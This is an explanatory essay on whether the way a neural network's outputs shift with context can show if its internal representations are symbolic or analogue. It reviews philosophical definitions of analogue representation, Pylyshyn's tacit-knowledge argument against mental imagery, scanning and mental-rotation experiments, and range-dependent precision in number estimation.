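# Can context-sensitivity of outputs reveal whether a neural network's internal representations are symbolic or analogue?

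## Symbolic and analogue representations, and how a neural network can contain them

A representation is a state of a system that stands for something, as the height of a mercury column stands for a temperature or a pattern of brain activity for a place. Cognitive scientists and philosophers commonly divide representations into two kinds. Symbolic representations, such as words, numerals and binary code, consist of separate elements that combine according to rules. Analogue representations, such as thermometers and maps, have a property that varies with what they represent. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about which kind people use in mental imagery, and Zenon Pylyshyn based his argument on how people's responses change with their beliefs. The same question now arises for artificial neural networks. Their designers can read every number inside them, but the numbers are not marked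 as symbols or quantities.

### Content, format and medium

Suppose two towns are 40 kilometres apart. A road sign shows the distance as "40", a map drawn at one to a million places the towns 4 centimetres apart, and an electrical device that uses a tenth of a volt per kilometre holds a wire at 4 volts. All three representations have the same content, meaning what they are about, but they use different physical media (paint, paper and electric charge). The numeral also differs from the other two in format, meaning how a representation carries its content. A longer distance requires a longer line on the map and a higher voltage in the wire, but on the sign the paint only has to take a different shape. The philosopher Corey Maley, in *Structural and Analog Representation*, gives the example of two thermometers. A column of 74 centimetres is taller than one of 73, while the digits "74" are just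 a different sequence from "73".

A representation's medium does not determine its format. David Lewis (1971), in *Analog and Digital*, described a computer that reads the voltages between 36 pairs of wires in order, taking each positive voltage as a 1 and each negative voltage as a 0, to form a binary number. Omitting leading zeros, 40 kilometres is represented as 101000. Changing the distance to 39 kilometres (100111) reverses four of the voltages, while changing it from 40 to 8 kilometres (001000) reverses only one. The medium is still voltage, but closer distances no longer always have more similar electrical states.

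The same physical pattern can be either a symbolic or an analogue representation. *The Structure of Analog Representation* (Lee, Myers and Rabin, 2022) compares a spy who taps out Morse code on a desk with a geologist who taps out the rhythm of a seismic wave. The taps could be indistinguishable, yet the spy's are symbolic and the geologist's analogue. The paper concludes that format lies in the interpretation function, the rule that leads from a physical state to its content. It also describes two maps that use the same 100 shades of red for the same 100 population densities. One mapmaker assigned the shades one at a time from a list, and the other followed the rule "darker means denser". If the list happens to match the rule, both maps pair shades with densities identically, but the paper still classes the first as symbolic and the second as analogue. Not everyone will accept a difference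 in format that doesn't affect which states are paired with which contents. Anyone who does accept it has to look for format in how a system gets from a state to its content.

A symbolic representation is built from discrete, recombinable elements whose physical properties need not vary with the quantity represented. This is close to the classical account of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence. As Rosenbloom (2023) summarises it in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, symbols are distinct physical patterns that compose into larger expressions, and an expression designates a thing if its use depends on the nature of that thing. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, ask for more before they call a format language-like. The first four of their six properties are discrete constituents, role-filler independence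 (an element stays the same whichever role it fills, as "Anna" does in "Anna saw Ben" and "Ben saw Anna"), predicate–argument structure and logical operators.

A symbolic system can still treat 23 as closer to 24 than to 99. Popov (2026), in *Are Cognitive Representations Propositional, Analog, or Something Else?*, notes that in a purely symbolic model of arithmetic these are just three different symbols, and a modeller who wants a notion of distance between them has to add a procedure to compute it. The closeness comes from that procedure, not from the form of the symbols.

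### Rival definitions of the analogue

A representation is analogue if some property of it varies systematically with the quantity it represents. Many people would say that this definition leaves out the essential thing, continuity. The best-known account that includes it is Nelson Goodman's (1968), on which a scheme for representing numbers is analogue if it is dense, meaning that between any two marks there could always be a third, standing for a number in between. A digital scheme must not be dense. *The Analog/Digital Distinction in the Philosophy of Mind* (Epp, 1993) sets out Goodman's two requirements for a notation. No mark may belong to two types at once, and it must be possible, at least in theory, to tell which type a mark belongs to.

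Lewis replied with counterexamples from engineering. Analogue computers of his day took in numbers as electrical resistances, with 137 ohms standing for 137. A technician might set the resistance by sliding a contact along a wire, or by turning a switch that adds one-ohm resistors one by one. With the switch, the representation is no longer dense, so Goodman would have to call it digital, yet the computer works on the same principle. Lewis proposed that both cases are analogue because they represent a number by a simple physical magnitude, such as resistance or weight.

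Maley (2020), in *Analog Computation and Representation*, turned this into a more exact definition. Let *P* be the property that does the representing and *Q* the quantity it represents. The representation is analogue, with resolution *r*, if *P* is a monotonic function of *Q*, which means that *P* never reverses direction as *Q* grows. When two values of *P* differ by at least *r*, the values of *Q* they represent must also differ, and in the corresponding order. *Q* can still change a little without any change in *P*. A clock hand that ticks once a second meets the definition. The hand stands still between ticks, but whenever it has moved on, time has passed, and a larger angle means a later moment. A slight wobble after each tick is smaller than *r* and so represents nothing.

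Those who equate "analogue" with "continuous" can cite an established engineering literature that treats the words as synonyms, which Schonbein points to and Maley acknowledges. Maley counters that some analogue computers contained a rotating switch that broke contact with one wire before touching the next, so the voltage jumped from one value to another. Engineers chose this design because a smooth approximation would have let small errors accumulate.

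Density is also too broad a criterion for analogue representation. Lee and his co-authors imagine infinitely many shades of red, each paired at random with a population density. The scheme is dense, but a slightly darker shade could stand for a far emptier district, so no one could infer anything about population density from the order of the shades.

A third definition comes from the imagery debate, where the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn has long defended a format he calls depictive. In a depiction, each part of the representation corresponds to a part of the object, and the distances between parts of the representation preserve those between the matching parts of the object. A depiction of a chair has to give it some orientation and size, while a description can leave out which way the chair faces. This definition is stricter than covariation. The voltage in the example of the two towns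 is analogue but not depictive, since a single voltage has no parts with distances between them.

| Representation of the distance | Density | Covariation | Depiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage from a smoothly turning dial | analogue | analogue | not depictive |
| Voltage from a switch with one-kilometre steps | not analogue | analogue | not depictive |
| Continuous voltages paired with distances at random | analogue | not analogue | not depictive |
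| Scale map drawn on paper | analogue | analogue | depictive |
| The same map as a grid of pixels | not analogue | analogue | depictive |
| The numeral "40" | not analogue | not analogue | not depictive |

The choice of definition matters for neural networks because digital computers hold every number to a limited precision. On the density definition, a network running on one could never contain an analogue representation, and no experiment would be needed to show this. The covariation definition leaves open whether a network contains one, and it fits existing practice in neuroscience. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, counts a neuron's firing rate as analogue when it rises with the intensity of a stimulus.

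### The parts of a neural network

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit holds a number, its activation, and each connection between units has a numerical weight that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In the standard design that Rosenbloom describes, unit *j* multiplies each incoming activation *x*ᵢ by the connection's weight *w*ᵢⱼ, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function *g*, so its activation is *g*(Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ). Rosenbloom's example is a tiny network that learns to answer one word with another. It has six input units, two middle layers of three units each and six output units, which makes 45 weights if every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The list of activations that a layer produces for a given input is called an activation vector.

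Language models are much larger networks that work on text. The text a model receives, including any instructions and examples, is the prompt. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or digits, and gives each an index number from a fixed vocabulary. The numeral "40" may be one token or two, depending on the model. The network converts each index into a vector, which successive layers transform. Most current language models are transformers, in which an operation called attention also lets the vector at one position take in information from the vectors at others. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into output probabilities that add up to one. A program uses those probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

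Training sets a network's weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. Popov compares the weights to dispositions, which determine what the network can represent, while the activations are what it represents at a given moment. If a new instruction in the prompt changes a model's answer, it does so by changing the activations.

Tokens are discrete and output probabilities are graded, but neither fact shows whether the representations in between are symbolic or analogue. A network might turn the token "40" into an analogue quantity in its early layers and back into a token at the end. Or it might give "40" a probability of 0.6 and "45" a probability of 0.2 because it is uncertain between two symbols. Popov illustrates the second possibility with ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition that stores facts as symbols. Each fact has a numerical activation level, which depends on how often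 and how recently the system has used it. This level affects the chance of recalling the fact but does not change its symbolic format.

### Levels of description

A computer stores each of a neural network's activations as a string of binary digits, often 16 of them, which allows at most 65,536 different values. This digital storage doesn't show whether the network's representations are symbolic or analogue. The digits encode numbers, and a layer's activations together form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. Patterns in that space can be of either kind.

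In an invented layer of just two units, a distance of *D* kilometres gives the first unit an activation of 0.03*D* and the second 0.04*D*. Forty kilometres then gives the vector (1.2, 1.6), and sixty gives (1.8, 2.4). As the distance grows, the vector moves along a straight line, which researchers call a direction in activation space. Its position on that line is 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second, which is 2.0 for forty kilometres and 3.0 for sixty. The representation is analogue because this position rises with the distance. The limited precision of the stored numbers limits its resolution, as ticking does for the clock, but the representation is still analogue.

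Now suppose that the layer gives 40 kilometres the vector (1, −1), 41 kilometres (−1, 1) and 60 kilometres (1, −0.5). Both units still help to represent every distance, but the vector for 40 is now nearer to the one for 60 than to the one for 41. Representations that spread over many units in this way are called distributed. A distributed representation need not be analogue, although people often take "distributed" to mean "analogue". Both of the invented layers are distributed, but only the first is analogue. An analogue representation need not be distributed either, since one unit whose activation rises with distance would be enough. Epp similarly thought that parallel distributed processing, as such networks were then called, was analogue in some cases and not in others.

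Discrete clusters are the likeliest place for symbols in such a space. Imagine that the vectors for "north", over thousands of different sentences, all fall close together, that those for "south" fall close together somewhere else, and that later layers respond in the same way to any vector within a cluster. The exact position inside the cluster then carries nothing, much as the exact shape of a handwritten 4 does not matter so long as it is legible. Clusters of this kind would meet Goodman's two requirements, at least approximately. For a symbolic representation in the full sense they would also have to recombine, with the same cluster for "north" serving in "north of the river" and "the north wind". (Whether a symbol can survive if each new context shifts its vector is a further difficulty, which Paul Smolensky raised in the 1980s.)

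Some definitions of a symbol are too broad to separate symbolic from analogue representations. Rosenbloom defines a symbol as an atom that contains no smaller atoms and is distinct from all others. By this definition, every unit of a network is a symbol with a number attached, and the whole network is what he calls a hybrid symbol system. The definition may help him reconcile two traditions in artificial intelligence, but it can't distinguish the two invented layers because it would apply equally to both.

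The opposite danger is to find analogue representations everywhere. Even for the scrambled code, one could write a look-up table that turns (1, −1) into 40 and (−1, 1) into 41, and the result would rise with the distance. Lewis met this problem in his binary computer, where the number encoded by the 36 voltages is, strictly speaking, also a physical magnitude, because it can be calculated from them. He therefore counted magnitudes as analogue only if they were "primitive or almost primitive", meaning basic to physics or definable from basic ones with little arithmetic. A position along one direction seems simple enough to pass such a test and a look-up table does not, though Lewis admitted that his distinction was not sharp.

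Another safeguard is to check whether the rest of the network uses the pattern. No designer gave a trained network an interpretation rule such as "darker means denser", so the network's own operations have to fill that role. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, argues that a relation between internal states represents a relation between things only if some operation exploits it. Attention is such an operation, because it compares vectors by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the results. If position along a direction rises with distance but no later layer uses it, the correlation is weak evidence that the network represents distances in that format.

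### One variable in one task

Many familiar representations mix the two formats. A road map places towns analogically and names them symbolically. Lee and his co-authors describe a thermometer whose column shows the temperature by its height and the cloud cover by its colour (blue for clear, yellow for partly cloudy, red for overcast). They classify one feature at a time, treating the height as perfectly analogue and the colour as perfectly symbolic. A single label for the whole thermometer would obscure this difference.

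Language models probably need the same treatment, since Mallory finds several kinds and formats of representation in their architecture. A model that answers questions about distances might represent the identities of towns as clusters and the distance between them as a position along a direction. It might also represent the distance both as the token "40" and as a magnitude, using the token to repeat the figure and the magnitude to determine which of two towns is nearer. Asking whether a network is symbolic or analogue is therefore useful only when the question specifies a variable and a task.

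Outsiders can often see only a network's outputs. Suppose a model gives the distance by road as 40 kilometres, then answers 65 after the prompt mentions a closed bridge and a detour of 25 kilometres. A network that adds numerals would make this change, and so would one that moves a point along a line, so the change shows that the model has taken in the new information but not which format it uses. Other changes might reveal more about the format. Lee and his co-authors observe that one can reassign a single symbol in a symbolic system without affecting the rest, while in an analogue system it is hard to alter one assignment without disturbing many others. If a prompt gave one number a new meaning, and the model's answers about neighbouring numbers also shifted, that might count in favour of an analogue format. Even this would depend on how the network carried out the instruction, since a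 network with analogue magnitudes could leave them unchanged and swap only the one answer at the very end.

The question compares two hypotheses, one symbolic and one analogue, about how a network represents a particular variable in a particular task. Each includes an account of the operations that turn the representation into an answer. An observation favours the analogue hypothesis only to the extent that it is more probable under that hypothesis than under the symbolic one. We therefore need to know which changes in output, when the informational context changes, would be more likely under one format than the other.

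## Pylyshyn's argument from the effect of beliefs on mental imagery

People often describe imagining something as looking at a picture in the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*, most laypeople and experts probably still accept some form of this picture theory, although many philosophers and psychologists have argued against it. In the 1970s psychologists began timing how long people took to shift their attention across imagined objects, and the results suggested that mental images have an analogue format. Pylyshyn replied that a fixed analogue mechanism could not fully explain these results.

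### Scanning an imagined map

Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball (1978), in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, drew a map of a fictional island with seven objects on it, including a hut, a tree and a well. Eleven students learned the map by drawing it from memory until they could place every object to within 0.64 centimetres. They then pictured the map and focused on one object. When they heard the name of another, they imagined a black speck flying straight to it, and pressed a button when the speck arrived. The 21 pairs of objects were all different distances apart. Average response times rose almost linearly with distance, with a correlation of 0.97.

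In an earlier experiment by Kosslyn, people took longer to scan an imagined speedboat from the motor to the anchor than from the motor to the porthole. But they also passed more parts of the boat on the way to the anchor, so someone running through a memorised list of parts, without any spatial image, would show the same delay. The 1978 team therefore had 12 students picture three letters on a line, with the target letter about 5, 10 or 15 centimetres from the starting point and up to two other letters in between. Extra distance added the same amount of time however many letters lay in between.

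A list could still reproduce the effect of distance on response time if it contained blank entries for empty space. To test this, the team gave 11 new students the island map and told them only to decide, as fast as possible, whether the named object was on it. These students also began by picturing the map and focusing on one object, but they did not have to consult the image for their answer. The correlation between time and distance fell to 0.09. Kosslyn and colleagues argued that a list with blanks would have slowed these students over longer distances too, so the earlier students' delay must have come from scanning the image itself.

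They concluded that mental images preserve distances much as pictures do. They called images "quasi-pictorial" because they did not mean that images have a literal size in centimetres. *The medium and the message in mental imagery* (Kosslyn, 1981) described images as temporary structures in an analogue spatial medium, which people generate from more abstract representations in long-term memory. The medium is a lasting part of the mind that holds one image after another, as a screen does. In a computer simulation that Kosslyn had built with a colleague, the medium was sharpest at its centre, and scanning moved the image across the medium until the wanted object reached the centre. A more distant object has further to move, which would explain why scanning to it takes longer.

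### Tacit knowledge and functional architecture

Pylyshyn accepted the finding but disputed its cause. In *Mental imagery*, Pylyshyn (2002) points out that a symbolic record of a longer distance is not itself longer, so nothing in it would slow anyone down. But people know that looking across a whole real map takes longer than looking across a corner of it. If someone asks them to imagine looking from the hut to the well, they may take this as a request to reproduce what seeing the map would be like, including how long it would take.

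He calls this tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that guides behaviour though its holder may be unable to state it, such as speakers' knowledge of the grammar of their own language. The relevant knowledge in imagery experiments covers only what things look like and how events unfold, not theories about the brain or predictions of experimental results. When other researchers found that people often failed to predict the results of scanning experiments, Pylyshyn replied that asking for predictions tested people's opinions about psychology, not their knowledge of what seeing is like.

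His explanation also differs from the charge that participants try to please the experimenter. Pinker, Choate and Finke (1984) describe critics who argued that participants worked out the purpose of a scanning experiment and deliberately timed their responses to fit. Better experimental design can deal with that problem, and none of the students who scanned the island map reported suspecting the hypothesis. Pylyshyn's explanation doesn't require participants to suspect it. He gives the example of imagining a performance of Chopin's Minute Waltz. Anyone who finished in ten seconds would have failed to do what was asked, so the fact that people take about a minute shows nothing about how they represent music.

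To decide between the two explanations, Pylyshyn distinguishes tacit knowledge from functional architecture, the fixed mechanisms of a system. New information does not directly alter these mechanisms. A woman who hears that a road has closed changes her route, but the mechanisms she uses to plan a route stay the same. Information can still alter such mechanisms indirectly, as when she reads about a drug and decides to take it, and the drug changes how her brain works.

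Pylyshyn illustrates the distinction with an imaginary box that emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short pulse, except after the sequence long-short-long-short. An engineer would not find the cause of this pattern in the wiring. The box transmits English words in Morse code, in which two short pulses stand for *i*, one stands for *e*, and long-short-long-short stands for *c*, so the pattern is the spelling rule "*i* before *e* except after *c*". If the box transmitted German, in which *ei* is very common, the pattern would no longer hold, even with the same wiring. The wiring turns letters into pulses, but it does not explain why the pulses come in that order.

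Colour filters are a similar case from imagery. Overlapping yellow and blue filters let green light through, but people who don't know how filters combine generally imagine the wrong colour. Pylyshyn attributes to Kosslyn the view that the imagined colour comes from a property of imagery itself. Pylyshyn objects that people can make the overlap any colour they like, so their knowledge must determine which colour they "see". But some people report one colour when they imagine the filters and another when they are simply asked what colour the overlap would be. Pylyshyn replies that people can use the same knowledge in different ways. If they imagine a teacher writing "759 + 356 =" on a blackboard, the number they "see" next depends on whether they work out the sum or just guess.

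### The argument step by step

The test that Pylyshyn proposes is cognitive penetrability. A pattern of responses is cognitively penetrable if it changes with a person's beliefs or goals in a way rationally connected to their content. A participant who has just received bad news may answer slowly all afternoon. Her beliefs have affected her response times, but the news implies nothing about maps, so this change would not count. His argument about scanning can be set out as follows:

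1. Functional architecture does not change directly when a person acquires new information.
2. If people have an analogue medium for images, it belongs to their functional architecture.
3. The relation between distance and scanning time changes with people's beliefs about the task, in a way rationally connected to those beliefs.
4. The medium therefore cannot explain the relation by itself.
5. Processes that depend on beliefs, goals and tacit knowledge must explain at least part of it.

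If the medium alone determined how scanning time depends on distance, two people with the same kind of medium and the same map would show the same relation, whatever they believed about the task. If they show different relations, something besides the medium must also affect it.

By definition, architecture does not change with information, so no experiment could refute that claim. The definition leaves open which mechanisms belong to the architecture, and a defender of images could say that the medium does not. But this would give up most of what made the theory attractive, because Kosslyn's account uses a lasting medium, in which temporary images form, to explain why everyone is supposed to take longer to scan longer distances.

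Pylyshyn supported the claim that the relation changes by citing two experiments. In one, he and Liam Bannon showed people a real map that had a light at each landmark. People could switch the lights themselves, and whenever one came on, another went out at the same moment. They then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the next light. The time they took did not depend on the distance between the lights. Nothing had travelled between the lights on the real map, so they had no reason to imagine anything travelling.

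In the other experiment, people focused on one place on a map they had memorised, heard the name of a second place, and gave the direction of the first from the second. Someone who began at the tower and then heard "tree" might answer that the tower was at two o'clock from the tree. She had to consider the map from the position of the tree, but how she got there from the tower no longer seemed to matter. The distance between the two places again had no effect on how long people took to answer.

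Pylyshyn, in *Seeing and Visualizing*, describes both experiments without giving the number of participants or the size of any correlation. This makes the results harder to judge. An effect as strong as the one Kosslyn and colleagues found would be difficult to miss, but a small experiment could miss a much weaker one. Pylyshyn also accepts his critics' complaint that both experiments only demonstrate the obvious, because everyone knows that they can skip from place to place in imagination. He wonders why, in that case, psychologists ever took scanning times as evidence about the nature of the mind.

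### Whether the participants used their images

Kosslyn and colleagues had already made the effect of distance disappear three years before Pylyshyn published his experiments, by telling students to answer as fast as possible. They took this to mean that the students had answered without using their images. Pylyshyn's participants may have done the same. Someone who knows a map well could store the position of each landmark as a pair of numbers and calculate directions from those. She could also form a new image centred on the second place, without scanning from the first. (Kosslyn and colleagues had suggested something similar to explain why another psychologist, Lea, found no effect of distance.) In either case, we could not infer anything about distances in an image from her response times.

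This defence needs some way of telling when people use their images other than the times themselves. Otherwise, the claim that times rise with distance whenever people scan becomes true by definition, a circularity Pylyshyn warns against. Kosslyn and colleagues did have some independent evidence. Students who only had to answer quickly were faster overall than those who scanned, which suggests they used a different method. The team also interviewed participants and excluded those who said they had followed the imagery instructions less than 75 per cent of the time. The direction task is harder for them to explain away because Pylyshyn told people to refer to their images, though the instruction doesn't prove that anyone did.

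Pylyshyn's own explanation does not easily account for another of the 1978 results. Eleven students "zoomed in" on the first object until the rest of the island was out of view, and answered only when they could "see" the second. Their instructions did not mention scanning or a moving speck, yet the correlation between time and distance was 0.89, which the experimenters had not expected. If times rise with distance only when people are asked to imagine a journey, they should not have risen here.

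Pylyshyn could answer that a person with her nose against a real map has to move to see the rest of it, and that the students were simulating this. The answer is plausible, but it shows how many different results his account can explain. He writes that if imagery results did not match real seeing, the obvious explanation would be that people had misunderstood the instructions or did not know what the scene would look like. On that view, an ordinary scanning experiment can hardly count against the tacit knowledge account, so it can't strongly support that account either.

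### Beliefs can control an analogue medium

Even if people used their images in every task, their beliefs might have changed only how they used them. Suppose the response time is *t* = *a* + *d*/*v*, where *d* is the distance across the image, *v* is the speed of scanning and *a* is the time for everything else, such as hearing the word and pressing the button. Let *a* be 1 second and *v* be 20 centimetres a second. The response time is 1.2 seconds for an object 4 centimetres away and 1.8 seconds for one 16 centimetres away. If the experimenter asks for slower scanning and *v* falls to 10, the times become 1.4 and 2.6 seconds. If she asks people to jump straight to the object, *d*/*v* drops out and both times are 1 second. People's beliefs have changed the pattern of response times in each case, although the distances in the image are the same.

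This shows that cognitive penetrability is compatible with an analogue medium, but it does not refute Pylyshyn's argument, which concludes only that the medium cannot explain the pattern by itself. Pylyshyn responds by asking what the medium then contributes. People can imagine scanning quickly, slowly, at a changing speed or not at all. If the medium prevents none of these, he argues, the process that people choose explains the whole pattern, and the theory could drop the medium without loss. A system that stored the numbers 16 and 20, divided the first by the second and waited 0.8 seconds would produce the same times, since different pairings of representation and process can yield the same behaviour.

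Kosslyn maintained that the medium does set a limit. According to Pylyshyn, he held that people can control how fast they scan an image but cannot remove the effect of distance when they shift attention across it. Pylyshyn thought his own experiments showed this to be plainly false. He added that an earlier computer model by Kosslyn and others had included a "jump" operation to allow for such flexibility. Kosslyn could still make a narrower claim, that the medium makes longer distances take longer whenever people move through an image continuously. Testing this claim requires knowing whether people ever move through images continuously.

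In 1999, Pylyshyn and Jonathan Cohen asked people to imagine an object moving through a region with nothing visible in it, for example in the dark, and to judge where the object was at various moments. People were poor at this. If a point moved across a medium, its position should have been available all the way along, so the result counts against continuous scanning. It is better evidence than the time of a single button press at the end, because it concerns the movement itself.

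Borst and Kosslyn (2008) provide evidence on the other side. They found that how fast people scanned mental images was highly correlated with how fast they scanned visible displays, and concluded that people represent and process imagined and visible things in similar ways. We would expect this correlation if imagery and vision share a spatial medium. But a person who tacitly knows how quickly she looks around would also imagine looking around at that speed, so the correlation does not distinguish the two explanations very well.

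### Mental rotation under contrary instructions

In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of objects made from small cubes and asked whether the two objects had the same shape. People took longer the further one object was turned relative to the other, and the time increased almost linearly with the angle. Many psychologists concluded that people rotate a mental image of one object until it lines up with the other. In *The Imagery Debate* (1981), Pylyshyn claimed that changes in the instructions and the form of the task could critically influence mental rotation as well as scanning.

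Borst, Kievit and colleagues (2011), in *Mental Rotation Is Not Easily Cognitively Penetrable*, put this to the test with 72 people, whom they divided into three groups. They told one group to rotate the object mentally. Another group was to imagine it jumping into position in a single leap, and the remaining group was to compare the parts of the two objects without rotating anything. Each group heard that its own method was the most efficient. Everyone also did a second task, which was to decide whether tilted letters and digits were normal or mirror-reversed. If people only act out what they believe should happen, the groups told to leap or to compare parts should have taken no longer over larger angles. In fact all three groups did, and at similar rates:

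| Instruction | Objects made of cubes (milliseconds per degree) | Letters and digits (milliseconds per degree) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate the object | 12.4 | 4.1 |
| Make it leap | 11.5 | 3.3 |
| Compare the parts | 12.8 | 4.2 |

All the participants in the analysis said afterwards that they had followed their instructions carefully. Yet those who were supposed to make characters leap took 612 milliseconds longer, on average, when a character was upside down than when it was upright. Asking people whether they followed instructions therefore seems to be an unreliable check, in scanning experiments as well.

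The rate for letters and digits was about a fifth lower in the group told to leap than in the group told to rotate. The difference was not statistically significant, but Borst and colleagues admit that a larger sample might have confirmed it. They calculated that they had about a one-in-four chance of missing the kind of difference that tacit knowledge would predict in this task. The experiment therefore does not rule out some influence of instructions on speed. It is much stronger evidence against the idea that instructions alone create the rise in time, because the rise was large in every group.

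A further experiment tried to change what people knew about the objects. Twenty-four new participants watched unfamiliar objects turn through a full circle, in 2 seconds for half of them and in 8 seconds for the others. The experimenters then asked them to rotate similar objects in their minds at the speed they had seen. To match that speed exactly, response times would have had to rise by 5.5 milliseconds per degree of rotation in the fast group and 22.2 in the slow group. The actual increases were 9.8 and 11.4, which did not differ significantly from each other or from the same groups' rates before they watched the objects. Participants seem to have tried to comply, because those who had watched slow objects took longer to respond overall and those who had watched fast ones took less time, even when the two objects already lined up and needed no rotation. They could change how quickly they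 answered overall but not how much time each extra degree took.

Instructions may have mattered less here than in scanning because a judgement about two shapes is either right or wrong, so a person who merely waited for a suitable time would still have to work out the answer. In scanning, only the participant can say when an imagined speck has reached the well. This can't be the full explanation, though, because Pylyshyn's direction task also had right answers and his participants showed no effect of distance.

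In *Seeing and Visualizing*, Pylyshyn concedes that the increase in response time with angle of rotation does not appear to be cognitively penetrable, at least when people have to tell a shape from its mirror image. He says he had tried to make this clear in 1979, but that is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 1981. In his 1979 experiments, the apparent speed of rotation depended on the complexity of the figure and on how natural a part of it people had to find. This is evidence against an image that turns rigidly as a whole, but it shows an effect of the stimulus and the task, not of people's beliefs.

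Pylyshyn still does not accept that people rotate a picture in their heads. He thinks the computation the task requires, together with the limits of working memory, most likely explains the response times. A system could take a structured description of an object, work out a description of it at a slightly different angle, and repeat this until the two objects matched. Small steps might make it easier to keep track of how the parts fit together. Larger angles would need more steps, so response times would rise with angle even though nothing had rotated. Similarly, people take longer to find the fourth letter after M than the second, even though letters are symbols, because they have learned which letter comes next and must apply that knowledge several times. Telling them to skip straight to the answer would probably not help.

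### Why impenetrability is not enough

If a pattern of responses stays the same after new instructions, the cause may be the architecture or a belief that the instructions failed to change. People with phobias often know that the thing they fear is harmless, but knowing this does not cure them. Pylyshyn notes more generally that people don't give up a belief just because someone tells them it is false.

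The architecture responsible for an effect may also have nothing to do with imagery. People who watch a moving object and then recall where it stopped tend to place it too far forward. Some psychologists attributed this to the architecture of the imagery system, and parts of the effect seem to resist changes in belief. But there is evidence that people already see a moving object ahead of its real position, so part of the error may arise in vision, before memory or imagery is involved.

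Pylyshyn's statement of the test in *Mental imagery* contains a slip. He writes that cognitive penetrability is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for a pattern to be due to the architecture of the imagery system. This would mean that only patterns which change with beliefs can come from the architecture, which is the opposite of what he argues everywhere else. He should have written "impenetrability". A pattern produced by the architecture alone will not change with beliefs, so a pattern that does change cannot come from the architecture alone. But a pattern that stays the same could have another source.

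*Seeing and Visualizing* gets the direction of the relation right by treating penetrability as sufficient, but not necessary, for attributing a pattern to tacit knowledge. The sufficiency claim is still slightly too strong if it means attributing the whole pattern. In the example with *t* = *a* + *d*/*v*, the times change with beliefs about how fast to scan, but they also depend on the distances in an analogue image.

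### What follows about format

In 1981 Pylyshyn stated his conclusion more cautiously than many summaries suggest. He wrote that cognitively penetrable functions must be explained "at least in part" by processes governed by goals, beliefs and tacit knowledge, rather than by properties of an analogue mechanism. If his two experiments are sound and people used their images, the conclusion holds for map scanning. It doesn't hold in the same way for mental rotation, where the evidence that beliefs affect performance is much weaker.

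Pylyshyn's conclusion that people used tacit knowledge to produce the scanning times also doesn't show that the code is symbolic, because it leaves open how they stored that knowledge. The students who scanned the island must have remembered its distances quite accurately, since the distances in the maps they drew afterwards correlated 0.96 with the real ones, but they could have stored them symbolically or as analogue magnitudes. Pylyshyn also has to assume that people can produce time intervals proportional to a magnitude, and an analogue mechanism would be a natural way to do that. The tacit-knowledge explanation could therefore be correct even if the representation of distance was analogue.

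Both sides noticed that the tacit-knowledge explanation was incomplete. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) replied that tacit knowledge is not a complete explanation of imagery, "if it is an explanation at all", and that it was unclear what sort of theory Pylyshyn was proposing. Slezak (2002), in *What Happened to the Imagery Debate?*, took Pylyshyn's side but agreed that tacit knowledge is not a rival theory. He took it as a sign that such a theory should be sought in an account of how people represent beliefs and knowledge in general.

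Kosslyn and his co-authors thought that knowledge about the brain would be crucial for settling the debate. According to Pylyshyn (2003), a picture theory would then have to claim that a pattern of activity laid out like a map on the surface of the visual cortex underlies the experience of an image. He doubted that the neuroscientific findings supported this. But he accepted that the debate needed a claim about what is physically in the brain, because he thought a merely "functional" space could have any properties a theorist chose to give it.

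Pylyshyn's preferred position was that imagery uses the same form of representation as other reasoning and differs only in subject matter. He called this a null hypothesis, a default to hold until someone produces good evidence against it, and admitted that he did not really believe it. He suspected that imagery is special in some way, but thought that nobody had yet explained how.

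## Why context effects and response times can fit either format

Two assumptions made it seem that behavioural evidence could settle the imagery debate. Pylyshyn assumed that an analogue medium works the same way whatever a person knows or expects. Many of his opponents assumed that response times that rise steadily with distance indicate an analogue representation. Research on how people handle numbers gives reasons to doubt both.

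### An analogue scale that adjusts to its range

Many old voltmeters have a needle and a switch for choosing the range. At the 10-volt setting, a full sweep of the needle covers 0 to 10 volts. At the 100-volt setting, it covers 0 to 100, so the same wobble of the needle causes an error ten times as large. The meter is analogue at either setting, because the needle's angle rises with the voltage. But it shows 8 volts less precisely if the user expected a higher voltage and chose the 100-volt range.

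Efficient coding is the hypothesis that brains make adjustments of this kind. A system with limited precision does best to spend it on the values it is likely to meet, so its ability to tell two values apart should change with the range in use. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford (2026), in *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, tested this with 36 people, who saw a cloud of dots for half a second and estimated how many there were. Smaller errors earned them more money. The range of possible numbers was narrow, medium or wide, but its middle was always 60. Even when the display contained exactly 60 dots, people's estimates varied more when the range was wider:

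| Range of numbers | Standard deviation of estimates of 60 dots | Average error for all displays, as a share of the range's width |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 70 | 4.2 | 19.7% |
| 40 to 80 | 6.8 | 14.5% |
| 30 to 90 | 8.4 | 11.6% |

If people stretched a fixed scale over each range, as the voltmeter does, the error from the scale would grow in proportion to the range's width. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford added a constant error for giving the response and calculated from the two narrower ranges that the standard deviation should be 9.7 in the widest. The actual figure was 8.4, which is closer to the 8.7 expected if the variance (the square of the standard deviation) increases linearly with the width.

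They explain this by a trade-off between accuracy and effort. Suppose the brain measures a number by collecting noisy signals, and has to spread the limited span of each signal over the whole range. The error of a single signal is then proportional to the width *w* of the range. Averaging *n* signals divides the error by √*n*, but every signal uses energy. When the task is to estimate a number, the best compromise is to increase *n* in proportion to *w*, so the error grows as *w*/√*w*, which is √*w*.

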